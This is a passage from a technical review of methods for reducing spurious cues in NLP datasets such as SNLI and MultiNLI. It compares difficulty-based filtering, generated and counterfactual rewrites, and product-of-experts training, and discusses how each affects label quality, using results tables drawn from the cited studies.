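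Pruning with group labels raised accuracy in the group the model handled worst from 65.9 to 75.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 82.8 to 81.1 per cent. An older method that also uses group labels, but puts more weight on the worst group during training, reached 77.7 per cent in the worst group and 81.4 per cent on average. The text results therefore support the explanation of how models learn weak cues and the use of pruning when the cue is known, but they do not test pruning for unknown cues.

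### Why difficulty scores can mislead

A developer looking for unnamed cues can delete easy examples, as AFLite does, or hard ones, as Mulchandani and Kim do. The right choice depends on how strong the cue is, which is difficult to judge when nobody knows what the cue is.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for when a cue will dominate difficulty scores. Let α be the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and let β*ₛ* and β*𝒸* be the strengths of the cue and of the real content. In their simplified model of training with two labels, the cue dominates early on if

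β*ₛ*(2α − 1) > β*𝒸*.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples that agree with the cue minus the share that disagree. To dominate, a cue has to be 11 per cent stronger than the content at α = 0.95, and five times as strong at α = 0.6.

While the cue dominates, every example that agrees with it has an expected loss below log 2, the loss from an even guess between two labels, and every example that disagrees has a higher loss. A score based on loss therefore sorts examples by whether they follow the cue, regardless of how difficult their content is.

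Keeping only the "hard" examples gave inconsistent results, although it would retain those that contradict the cue if the difficulty score sorts examples by that cue. Fazla and Hashemi kept the hardest 10 per cent of four image datasets, according to a common difficulty score, and compared this with keeping a random 10 per cent. With the hardest examples, accuracy on the worst group was far higher on two datasets (88 per cent against 62, and 53 against 2) and far lower on the other two (35 per cent against 66, and 29 against 51).

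Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from ten datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. Two of the datasets are text, MultiNLI and CivilComments (a collection of online comments). They compared five ways of scoring examples and several rules for selecting them. Choosing difficult examples sometimes produced a less biased subset, but a less biased subset did not reliably produce a model that did well on its worst group.

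Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that two common scores based on a trained model's predictions were much better than chance at finding examples that contradict the cue, including in CivilComments. Scores based on distances between embeddings were close to chance on that dataset. Keeping only the examples that prediction-based scores rate as easy could therefore make a bias worse, because it would delete the examples that contradict the cue. The researchers see less risk of this with embedding distances, but such scores are also less likely to reduce the bias.

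Fazla and Hashemi try to solve the problem by measuring the difficulty of the cue and the content separately. They train one model with more weight on the examples that are already easy for it, so that it learns mainly the cue. They then freeze it and train a second model on top of its predictions, so that the second learns what the first missed. They give each example two scores, its average loss under each model during training.

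The method first selects examples that are hard for the cue model. It fills any remaining places with examples that follow the cue, using the second score to cover a range of content difficulty. In a standard test with pictures of birds, where the background is the cue, training on 10 per cent of the data raised accuracy on the worst group from 81.2 to 91.9 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 98.0 to 92.8 per cent. All four main benchmarks contain images, so these results do not show whether the method works for text.

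There is some evidence that a filter can reduce known cues in text without being given a list of them. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI examples that an earlier method had marked as ambiguous because a model's confidence in their labels fluctuated during training. After balancing the labels, they compared these examples with a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous examples had far fewer words with significant z-statistics, and the reduction included words weakly associated with a label as well as those strongly associated with one.

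### Could such a filter find a length cue?

AFLite's classifiers could probably use length, because Baillargeon and Lamontagne found that RoBERTa's representation of a text contains information about its length even before fine-tuning. But the classifiers could also use sentiment, which is obvious in most reviews, so AFLite would delete many clear reviews of every length along with those whose labels can be predicted from length. If the developer already suspects length, matching the classes on it is more precise.

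The distraction tests come closest to checking AFLite for this problem. They include pairs whose premises were lengthened with irrelevant words. On the distraction category as a whole, the model trained on filtered data did no better than the model trained on all of SNLI.

Developers can also use AFLite to find possible shortcuts without accepting its deletions. Sakaguchi and colleagues discovered the sentiment pattern by reading the problems AFLite had removed. A developer could compare the deleted examples with the rest on length, vocabulary and source, and have someone who knows the task judge which differences are legitimate. The developer can then add the other differences to the list for z-filtering, and keep the clear, correctly labelled examples that AFLite would have deleted.

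## Does generated text help against cues other than length?

Replacing random words with a masked language model has barely reduced the word cues in NLI. Generated text helped more when researchers targeted particular cues and discarded the examples that repeated them. Another approach, editing a text until its correct label changes, has had mixed results.

### Replacing words at random

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with and without masked-word rewrites. They masked 30 per cent of the content words in each hypothesis and replaced each masked word with a random choice from a larger BERT's 100 most likely replacements. Each rewrite kept the original's label, and adding the rewrites doubled the training data.

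The first two rows below cover tests where cues in the hypothesis point to the wrong label. The stress tests add distractions such as irrelevant phrases and spelling errors. The last column gives the scores of a BERT model that Wu and colleagues trained on unaltered MultiNLI two years later.

| Test | No rewrites (%) | With rewrites (%) | Later model, no rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only classifier fails | 72.2 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
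| Word patterns mislead | 73.9 | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 63.8 | 64.4 | 53.5 |
| Misleading words in both sentences | 65.4 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| Related and opposite words | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| Stress tests | 63.5 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| Average | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.2 |

Wu and colleagues reprint another study's scores with rewrites beside those of their own untreated model. Comparing them misleadingly suggests that rewriting raises the HANS score by 11 points and lowers the stress-test score by four. Compared with the baseline from the same study, rewriting raised these scores by 0.6 and 1.4 points, and the average by only 0.2. The two groups' untreated models differ by 10 points on HANS, so comparing scores across papers is a poor way to judge whether a treatment works.

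Rewriting lowered both scores for hypothesis cues by about a point, which is unsurprising because it leaves most cues in place. About 70 per cent of the content words remain with the same label, as do words such as "not", which the method never replaces. The length rewrites moved texts towards lengths that were rare in their class, but the word replacements here don't depend on which words are cues.

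The replacements can also make labels wrong. If the hypothesis "A dog is running" becomes "A dog is barking", the premise may no longer entail it. Human judges agreed with about 88 per cent of the labels in a sample of only 50 rewrites.

A second experiment had worse results. In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) applied nearly the same procedure to 20,000 SNLI examples. Average accuracy on six harder or out-of-distribution tests fell by between 1.0 and 5.9 points for each of the four models they trained. On sentiment, the average fell for both sizes of BERT and rose by less than a point for both sizes of RoBERTa.

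### Writing new examples from scratch

Wu and colleagues generate whole premise-hypothesis pairs instead of changing a few words. Their generator is GPT-2, a language model that writes from left to right. Z-filtering, which rejects examples containing the cues most strongly tied to their label, comes in twice:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 on the dataset so that it writes a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis to match.

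2. Discourage hypotheses that don't fit their label. Training pairs each real hypothesis with a wrong label and lowers the probability that GPT-2 would write it there.

3. Discourage cues. Z-filter the original dataset, then train GPT-2 to make the accepted examples more likely and the cue words in the rejected ones less likely.

4. Generate several million examples, 5 million in the case of SNLI.

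5. Train RoBERTa on the original dataset and keep only the generated examples whose label it gives a probability above 95 per cent.

6. Z-filter what remains.

The second and third steps use unlikelihood training, which lowers −log(1 − *p*) instead of the usual −log *p* for a word that the generator should avoid, where *p* is the word's probability. In the third step, Wu and colleagues penalise only the parts of a rejected example that carry the cue, because penalising every word made GPT-2 write ungrammatical text.

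The third step greatly reduces the share of generated examples that z-filtering rejects. Without it, z-filtering rejected about 85 per cent of the generated SNLI examples, compared with 77 per cent of the original ones, because GPT-2 had learned SNLI's cues along with its style. Wu and colleagues warn that adding such text unfiltered would strengthen the cues, although it did not lower accuracy in their tests. Adding about 3.2 million unfiltered examples to SNLI raised accuracy on SNLI-hard, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails, from 80.3 to only 80.8 per cent.

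BERT trained on 549,000 generated examples scored 88.6 per cent on the ordinary SNLI test with the confidence check and 75.4 per cent without it. However, the check relies on a model trained on the biased data, and that model may be less confident about examples that contradict a cue. Wu and colleagues report that the discarded examples were generally ungrammatical or mislabelled, but they don't measure how many useful examples were also discarded.

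### What the new examples add

The generated examples can join either the complete original dataset or the part of it that passes z-filtering. Wu and colleagues tried both, training BERT five times on each version:

| Training data | Examples | SNLI (%) | SNLI-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,000 | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| Original + new examples | 1,142,000 | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| Filtered original + new examples | 928,000 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
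| The same, cut to the original size | 549,000 | 87.6 | 82.4 |

The last row gives the fairest comparison because its dataset is the same size as the original. Accuracy on SNLI-hard rises by two points, so the gain doesn't depend on having more data. Filtering alone left accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.5 per cent.

Keeping the complete original dataset gives a smaller gain on SNLI-hard but doesn't lower accuracy on the ordinary test. Here the extra training of the generator seems to contribute as much as the final filter. With 1,142,000 examples, accuracy on SNLI-hard was 80.9 per cent with the plain generator, 81.5 with the one trained to avoid cues and 81.8 when z-filtering was added as well. Each of these gains is about as large as the variation between runs.

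The largest gain was on HANS. BERT trained on the original MultiNLI scored 54.4 per cent, little better than guessing. Adding new examples to the original raised this to 62.6 per cent, and adding them to the filtered original raised it to 67.7. But Liu and colleagues' untreated BERT scored 63.8 per cent, so part of the 13-point gain may reflect an unusually low baseline. With RoBERTa and SNLI as the starting dataset, the HANS score rose only from 65.3 to 66.9 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

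On the full set of tests from Liu and colleagues, the average rose from 71.2 to 75.4 per cent. HANS accounts for nearly half of that improvement. The score for misleading words in both sentences rose by 6.3 points, while the stress-test score barely changed. By the same measure, random word replacement had added 0.2 points, so designing the new text around known cues clearly helped.

It also took more computing time. Training the generator took about 24 hours per dataset on one A100 GPU, and generating the examples took another 35.

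### Product-of-experts training

Developers can also change the training objective and leave the examples alone. Product-of-experts training pairs the main classifier with a cue model that can use only the cue, such as a classifier that receives just the hypothesis. For each label *k*, it multiplies their probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one:

*p*′*ₖ* = *pₖbₖ* / Σ*ⱼ pⱼbⱼ*,

where *p* comes from the main classifier and *b* from the cue model. Training lowers the loss of this combined prediction. Afterwards, the developer discards the cue model and uses the main classifier alone.

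Suppose the cue model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main classifier still gives all three labels equal probability. The combined prediction is the same as the cue model's. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. If it is entailment, the loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Without the cue model, both losses would be about 1.1. The main classifier therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue predicts the wrong label.

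Wu and colleagues tried this with the original SNLI and with their best version of it:

| Training | SNLI (%) | SNLI-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, ordinary training | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| Filtered original + new examples, ordinary training | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Original data, product of experts | 90.3 | 82.9 |
| Filtered original + new examples, product of experts | 87.7 | 84.5 |

Product-of-experts training on the original data did as well on SNLI-hard as the full generation pipeline, and about two points better on the ordinary test set. A developer concerned only with cues in the hypothesis should probably try it first. Combining the two methods gave the best score on SNLI-hard, so their benefits don't fully overlap.

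On HANS, the new MultiNLI examples raised the product-of-experts score from 63.4 to 68.8 per cent. All the product-of-experts results come from single runs. Wu and colleagues also chose the method's two settings separately for each test, which makes its scores look somewhat better than they would on a test they had not tuned for.

The cue model can lower some scores if it covers the wrong cue. Liu and colleagues tested three cue models, one each for word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. With the overlap model, the HANS score rose from 63.8 to 71.0 per cent, but the score on examples with misleading word patterns fell from 73.9 to 70.1.

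Length was a particularly poor target in MultiNLI because it predicted little about the label. A classifier given only sentence lengths was 41.3 per cent accurate, six points better than always choosing the most common label. Product-of-experts training with this classifier as the cue model raised the score on a length-mismatch test by half a point, but ordinary accuracy fell from 83.5 to 80.9 per cent and the HANS score fell by more than four points.

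Multiplying in the predictions of all three cue models at once gave 61.5 per cent on HANS, slightly below ordinary training. Liu and colleagues did better by training three separate classifiers, each with less weight on the examples that were easy for one cue model, and combining their predictions. The combination scored 72.5 per cent on HANS and 84.5 per cent on ordinary MultiNLI. Some of the improvement may come from combining three classifiers, and running them takes about three times as much computing as running one.

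### Smaller gains for larger models

Wu and colleagues repeated their experiments with stronger classifiers. The table shows how many percentage points their data added. They used the filtered SNLI with new examples for the SNLI-hard column and the complete MultiNLI with new examples for the others. MultiNLI-hard is built the same way as SNLI-hard.

| Model | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI-hard, matched | HANS | Average of all seven tests |
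|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 2.5 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 1.7 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa large | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| ALBERT xxlarge | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Stronger models make fewer mistakes to begin with, but that explains only part of the decline in gains. On SNLI-hard, the new data removed about 13 per cent of BERT's errors and 7 per cent of ALBERT's. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method could benefit future models too, but the figures are also consistent with better pretraining gradually making this kind of correction unnecessary. On HANS, however, the largest models still gained almost three points.

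### Rewrites that change the label

All the methods so far try to produce text that fits a chosen label. Counterfactual rewriting instead makes a small edit to an existing example that changes its label. Suppose a premise describes a woman beside her two children, who are eating pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is entailed. Replacing "eating" with "drinking" turns it into a contradiction. The other words in the hypothesis now occur once with each label, so none of them predicts the label in this pair.

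The best-known collection comes from Kaushik and colleagues, who paid people to edit SNLI examples. *PairCFR* (2024) describes the set as having 2,266 original examples and four edited versions of each, two for each of the other labels. Editors changed the hypothesis in some versions and the premise in others.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether these edits were worth collecting. They trained RoBERTa on a combined 8,300 originals and edits, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, training on the edited data worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples. People take about as long to edit an example as to write one, so Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason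 to collect edits as training data.

The result may be because the edited set was less varied. Five versions of one example share most of their words, and the edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. The extra data also made the model less robust to negation. On stress tests that add "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, the model trained on edits did worse than even the one trained on the originals alone.

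### Why the edits can backfire

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In the pizza example, changing "two" to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. But if every edit changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, and a model trained on these pairs learns to ignore numbers even though they matter in the task.

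They show this in a simple linear model. Let *x* be a feature that editors leave alone and *y* the label, coded as 1 or −1. An original contributes *xy* to the correlation between them. Its edited partner has the same *x* and the opposite label, so it contributes −*xy*, and the two cancel. This happens whether *x* is an accidental cue or a real part of the task. If the edited features carry too little of the real information, the model has a larger error than one trained without counterfactuals.

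Joshi and He then sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| Training data | Tested on word replacements (%) | Tested on insertions (%) | Tested on negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

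As the theory predicts, training on word replacements or insertions helped with the same type of edit and hurt with the other types in the table, except that training on insertions also helped with deletions. Training on replaced phrases was another exception, beating ordinary SNLI on word replacements, insertions and deletions. Joshi and He attribute this to phrase replacement being broad enough to cover other types. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MultiNLI improved as the training set covered more types.

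Collecting more edits did not solve the problem. Counterfactual data worked better than the same amount of ordinary SNLI data only below about 2,000 examples, probably because later edits mostly repeated the earlier types. Training on edits instead of ordinary SNLI barely changed BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI (from 59.7 to 60.2 per cent), but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which is better pretrained, from 73.8 to 70.0 per cent.

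The editors also strengthened the negation cue, as contradictions made up an even larger share of the hypotheses with negation words after editing than before. On MultiNLI examples where a negation word appears without a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7 per cent after training on edits and 63.3 per cent after training on ordinary examples. Editors who needed a contradiction had evidently relied on "not", as SNLI's first writers had. The edits made the word-overlap cue stronger too.

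### Automatic counterfactuals

If human edits are too alike, a program might produce more varied ones. Wen and colleagues' system, AutoCAD, trains a classifier to find the words that most affect its prediction. It masks those words, uses the language model T5 to fill the gaps with text that fits a different label, and keeps the result if the classifier predicts the new label. Unlikelihood training stops T5 from restoring the original words. Combining this training with masking important words instead of random ones raised the share of label-changing rewrites from 32 to 69 per cent.

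The scores below are averages over the same six harder NLI tests as before.

| Model | No counterfactuals (%) | Human edits (%) | AutoCAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 60.4 | 65.4 | 68.4 |
| BERT large | 67.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| RoBERTa base | 72.1 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 75.1 | 78.1 | 78.3 |

AutoCAD beat the human edits in every row, but those edits cover at most 2,266 of the 20,000 originals, and AutoCAD could draw on far more. Huang and colleagues argued that ordinary examples would have helped as much. These results don't test that argument, because Wen and colleagues compared AutoCAD with other ways of generating text but not with adding more examples from SNLI, which has over half a million unused.

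AutoCAD can also mask the wrong words. If the classifier has learned to rely on "nobody", AutoCAD may replace that word. The rewrite then loses the cue, and "nobody" still appears only with its old label. Wen and colleagues reduce this risk by using only examples that the classifier labels correctly, but a classifier often labels an example correctly because of a cue. The words AutoCAD picked matched human choices only moderately, with an F1 of 0.46.

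Looser edits may help with variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) changes film reviews more freely than a minimal edit would. Classifiers trained on its rewrites beat those trained on data from earlier automatic methods on nearly every sentiment test, and beat those trained on human edits on most out-of-distribution tests. Human edits were still better training data for a test set made of human edits, perhaps because the two share a style.

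### Large language models as rewriters

Large language models can rewrite a text to fit a different label when instructed to, without special training. Jin and colleagues use one in CoBA, which first breaks a text into short statements of subject, verb and object. CoBA then checks which words matter to the predictions of several classifiers. It treats words important to most of the classifiers as the basis of the label, and words important to only a few as likely cues. The language model changes the statements that contain words the label is based on, keeps those that contain likely cues, and writes a new text from the result.

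The vote assumes that different models learn different cues. This is doubtful for SNLI, because all the classifiers train on the same data and the word "nobody" is useful to each. The vote would treat a cue that most of them had learned as part of the task.

In Jin and colleagues' tests on human-edited examples, CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 70.2 to 75.8 per cent on SNLI and from 52.3 to 87.2 per cent on film reviews. A problem with the baseline probably inflated the film-review gain, since 52.3 per cent is barely above guessing and an ordinary BERT that Wen and colleagues trained on other film reviews scored 87.5 per cent on human-edited ones. On SNLI, CoBA was only 0.2 points ahead of AutoCAD. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that reducing texts to simple statements loses detail and could introduce new cues.

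*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) targets SNLI's cues more directly. The method ranks two-word phrases by how strongly they predict a label, giving less weight to frequency than older measures do. This ranking puts "nobody is" at the top for contradiction. For examples with the highest-ranked phrases, GPT-5-mini edits the premise but not the hypothesis, so that "nobody is" appears equally often with its old label and a new one. Two language models must both approve each rewrite.

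Román Jaimes fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained classifier, on SNLI and then trained it further on 14,631 originals and their rewrites. In one version, each pass through the data also included an equal number of random SNLI examples. The last column counts a pair only if the model gets both the original and the rewrite right.

| Further training | Ordinary SNLI (%) | Both versions right (%) |
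|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Originals and rewrites | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| The same plus random SNLI examples | 88.4 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary examples prevented most of the loss on SNLI without lowering the other score. The two examples in each pair have the same hypothesis but different labels, so a classifier given only the hypothesis can't get both right. The improvement therefore can't come from the hypothesis alone.

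This result could still come from a new shortcut. Every rewrite switches the label between entailment and contradiction. If a classifier could recognise premises edited by GPT-5-mini, it could predict a label from the hypothesis alone and then switch it, without comparing the two sentences. The edits are small and may leave few traces, but the test would not expose this shortcut because its 468 rewrites come from the same pipeline as the training data. Testing the model on HANS or on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues would help to rule it out.

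## What do filtering and rewriting do to the quality of the data?

Filtering and rewriting can both damage a dataset while removing a cue. Filtering tends to delete clear, correctly labelled examples, so mislabelled examples make up a larger share of what remains. It can also leave too few examples of rare groups. Rewriting keeps all the originals but may add texts with wrong labels, awkward wording or recognisable traces of the model that wrote them.

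### Labelling errors survive the filter

A mislabelled example is usually hard for a classifier because its text fits a different label. Filters such as AFLite, which delete easy examples, therefore tend to keep mislabelled ones.

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) investigated this by tracking RoBERTa during training. After every pass through the data, they recorded the probability the model gave each example's label. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability.

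To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers changed 1 per cent of the labels in WinoGrande, a common-sense dataset by Sakaguchi and colleagues, and retrained the model. The changed examples now had low confidence, so the researchers built a simple detector that uses only confidence to spot wrong labels. In a similar experiment on SNLI, the detector flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the existing labels, and found that 76 per cent of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The figures for WinoGrande were 67 and 13 per cent, although the detector had flagged only 31 examples.

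Judging by the SNLI figures, about 6 per cent of the dataset is mislabelled or ambiguous. If a filter keeps a share *k* of the data and deletes none of these doubtful examples, they grow from a share *q* of the data to *q*/*k*. Keeping a third of SNLI could therefore raise the doubtful share from 6 to 18 per cent. The real increase would be smaller, because the detector missed more than half of the doubtful examples, and some of those are probably easy enough for a filter to delete.

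*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) also reports that hard examples are frequently mislabelled. It uses a different measure, pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI = log₂ *p*(label, given the text) − log₂ *p*(label, without the text).

A negative value means that the text makes the given label less likely. Hard examples had the lowest average PVI.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested AFLite by filtering the evaluation sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, where five people had labelled each example. They ran it with embeddings from each of 18 pretrained models in turn. The labellers mostly agreed on the examples that AFLite deleted in its first round. They agreed less on those that remained, and less still when the embeddings came from a stronger model. This helps to explain why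 human accuracy dropped by 10 points on Le Bras and colleagues' filtered SNLI. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

### How much the errors matter

Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on a third of each dataset, chosen in different ways. The diagnostic test and the Winograd Schema Challenge are separate collections that test the same kinds of reasoning.

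| Training data | SNLI test (%) | Diagnostic test (%) | WinoGrande validation (%) | Winograd Schema Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 61.8 | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Hardest third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the hardest third of the examples gave better scores than training on a random third on all four tests, so the extra labelling errors did not cancel the benefit of harder examples. The SNLI and diagnostic scores are the best of three runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.

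A model still needs some easy examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17 per cent of WinoGrande, its accuracy stayed at chance, although a random 17 per cent was enough to learn from. The model did learn when they replaced a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones.

Heavy label noise makes deleting easy examples riskier. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, replaced many training labels at random in two image datasets and a synthetic one, then deleted the easiest examples first. Accuracy collapsed because the wrong labels were among the last to be deleted. Deleting the hardest examples first initially raised accuracy. A developer should therefore estimate the label error rate before choosing whether to delete easy or hard examples.

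### Rare groups can disappear

Average accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) compared several deletion methods on image datasets. The method with the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, deleted some classes entirely when it cut the dataset to a tenth of its size.

Their remedy gives each class a quota based on its error rate in a preliminary model, with more places for harder classes, and then deletes at random within each class. They justify it with two classes of points on a line, each following a bell curve. If the classes are equal in size, the boundary with the lowest average error favours the less spread-out class. The two error rates become equal when the numbers kept, *N*₀ and *N*₁, match the standard deviations:

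*N*₀/*N*₁ = σ₀/σ₁.

In one example, the two classes have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. With equal numbers of points, the error rate is 4.8 per cent for the narrower class and 12.1 per cent for the wider one. Keeping half as many points from the narrower class as from the wider one makes both rates 9.1 per cent, but raises the average error from about 8.5 to 9.1 per cent. The formula assumes that points are deleted at random within each class, which is not true of a filter based on difficulty.

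In text, the groups most at risk are combinations of label and cue where the cue suggests the wrong label, such as entailed pairs with a negation word. Dharmasiri and colleagues kept a class-balanced 40 per cent of two text datasets and measured BERT's accuracy on the group it handled worst. They scored each example's difficulty using either a trained model's errors or distances between embeddings.

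| Examples kept | MultiNLI, worst group (%) | CivilComments, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.5 | 77.4 |
| Hardest, by model error | 46.0 | 63.0 |
| Easiest, by model error | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Hardest, by embedding distance | 55.2 | 77.8 |
| Easiest, by embedding distance | 58.3 | 79.3 |

Keeping only the examples with the lowest model error worked badly, as expected, because these mostly follow the cue. But keeping only those with the highest error lowered scores by about 14 points on both datasets, even though these subsets usually had a weaker link between cue and label. Dharmasiri and colleagues point out that the hardest examples include mislabelled and highly unusual ones. In their image tests with very small subsets, leaving out the hardest 3 per cent often improved accuracy on the worst group.

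### When the hard examples are counterfactuals

Difficulty scores cannot distinguish labelling errors from correct examples that contradict a cue. *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* (Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a sexism dataset that contains both. Of the 9,541 training texts, which include counterfactuals, 13 per cent are sexist.

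They ranked the texts by PVI or by a model's error early in training, deleted some of them, and trained BERT on the rest. The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100, when 30 per cent of each class was deleted. The first test set comes from the same dataset, including its counterfactuals, and the others are separate collections.

| Deleted | Same dataset | EXIST | EDOS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
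| Nothing | 73.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| Random | 63.6 | 36.6 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Easiest, by PVI | 46.6 | 34.3 | 43.0 | 21.1 |
| Hardest, by PVI | 78.8 | 58.7 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Easiest, by model error | 52.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 | 28.0 |
| Hardest, by model error | 76.6 | 52.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |

Deleting the hardest texts improved the scores, but the baseline was weak. A classifier that labels every text non-sexist would score about 34 on EXIST and 43 on EDOS. The untreated model scored only slightly higher than this on EXIST, so it evidently missed most of the sexist texts there. When trained without the easiest examples by PVI, the model scored almost exactly the same as that classifier. Much of the gain from deleting hard texts may therefore come from the model answering "sexist" more often.

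Filtering may also have deleted useful examples. Some of the deleted hard sexist texts had spelling mistakes or too little context, so removing them was reasonable. But many of the hard non-sexist ones were counterfactuals that kept gendered words while losing the sexist meaning. A model can learn from these that gendered words alone do not make a text sexist. Deleting them could strengthen the model's reliance on gendered words and still raise scores on EXIST and EDOS if the same words predict the label there. On HateCheck, which consists of test cases written by hand, none of the improvements was statistically significant.

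The cues in this dataset also carry real information. The strongest include "women should" and "than men", and a text about what women should do is more likely to be sexist than one about football. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that deletion may remove subtle or rare forms of sexism that a classifier needs to learn.

### One filled mask can change the label

Rewriting creates new labelling errors, because a masked language model can fill a gap with a word that fits the sentence but reverses its meaning. In these invented examples, the NLI premise is "Two men are playing chess in a park."

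| Text with a mask | Original word | New word | Label kept | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff were ___ helpful. | very | not | positive | negative |
| The men are ___. | outdoors | indoors | entailment | contradiction |
| The men are ___. | brothers | playing | neutral | entailment |

Rewriting harms the data when an edit changes the correct label but the example keeps the old one. *FlipDA* (2021) deliberately makes small edits that change the label, assigns the new label, and reports better results from training on the edited examples.

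Liu and colleagues checked the labels of their NLI rewrites by mixing 50 rewrites from each of four methods and asking three people to label them without knowing which method produced each one. They took the majority label as correct. They also compared the labels from three methods with their best classifier's predictions.

| Method | Labels correct, human check (%) | Labels matching the classifier (%) |
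|---|---|---|
| Translation into German and back | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| Masked language model, 30 per cent of content words | 88.1 | 83.5 |
| Swapping premise and hypothesis | 84.0 | not reported |
| Synonyms from a dictionary | 82.0 | 76.9 |

The audit covered only 50 examples, so the true figure for the masked language model could plausibly be between 76 and 94 per cent. Some of the apparent errors may also be ordinary disagreement, since human annotators in Le Bras and colleagues' tests matched the labels of unaltered SNLI pairs only 88.1 per cent of the time. Auditing some unaltered pairs too would have shown how many errors the rewriting added.

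Liu and colleagues tested one masking rate, so their audit doesn't show how quickly errors accumulate as more words change. Kesgin and Amasyali provide indirect evidence from sentiment classification. Their word-by-word method lowered accuracy by 2.7 points with four rewrites of each financial text. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points when BERT replaced only about a tenth of the words.

*People Make Better Edits* (2023) used PVI to examine automatically generated counterfactuals in sexism and hate speech detection. It concluded that someone should check the counterfactuals' labels by hand before training on them.

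A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the labels. Bayer and colleagues mention label smoothing, which replaces a single label with a probability for each possible label. If an NLI rewrite's original label has an 88 per cent chance of still being correct, that label would get 0.88 and the other two would get 0.06 each.

### Awkward text, near-copies and machine traces

Some rewrites no longer make sense. *Can vectors read minds better than experts?* (2021) audited several methods for rewriting children's answers to test questions and allowed experts to refuse to label incoherent answers. The methods differed substantially in quality.

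Training on ungrammatical text does not always hurt a classifier. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) reports that randomly swapping or deleting words helped more than replacing them with synonyms, although synonyms preserve labels better. But in Kesgin and Amasyali's tests, both random methods lowered accuracy on financial sentiment by about 2.5 points.

Light edits produce near-copies of the original texts. These copies add little information and repeat any labelling errors in the originals. Kesgin and Amasyali plotted the embeddings of real and rewritten texts and found that the two overlapped completely for every method except their own, which can change every word.

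Rewrites can also distort measurements. If a rewrite is in the training data and its original is in the test data, the test partly measures memorisation. Rewrites can also make the z-statistic misleading, because it grows with the square root of the number of examples. Adding four near-copies of every text would multiply it by √5, or about 2.2, without any new evidence of a cue.

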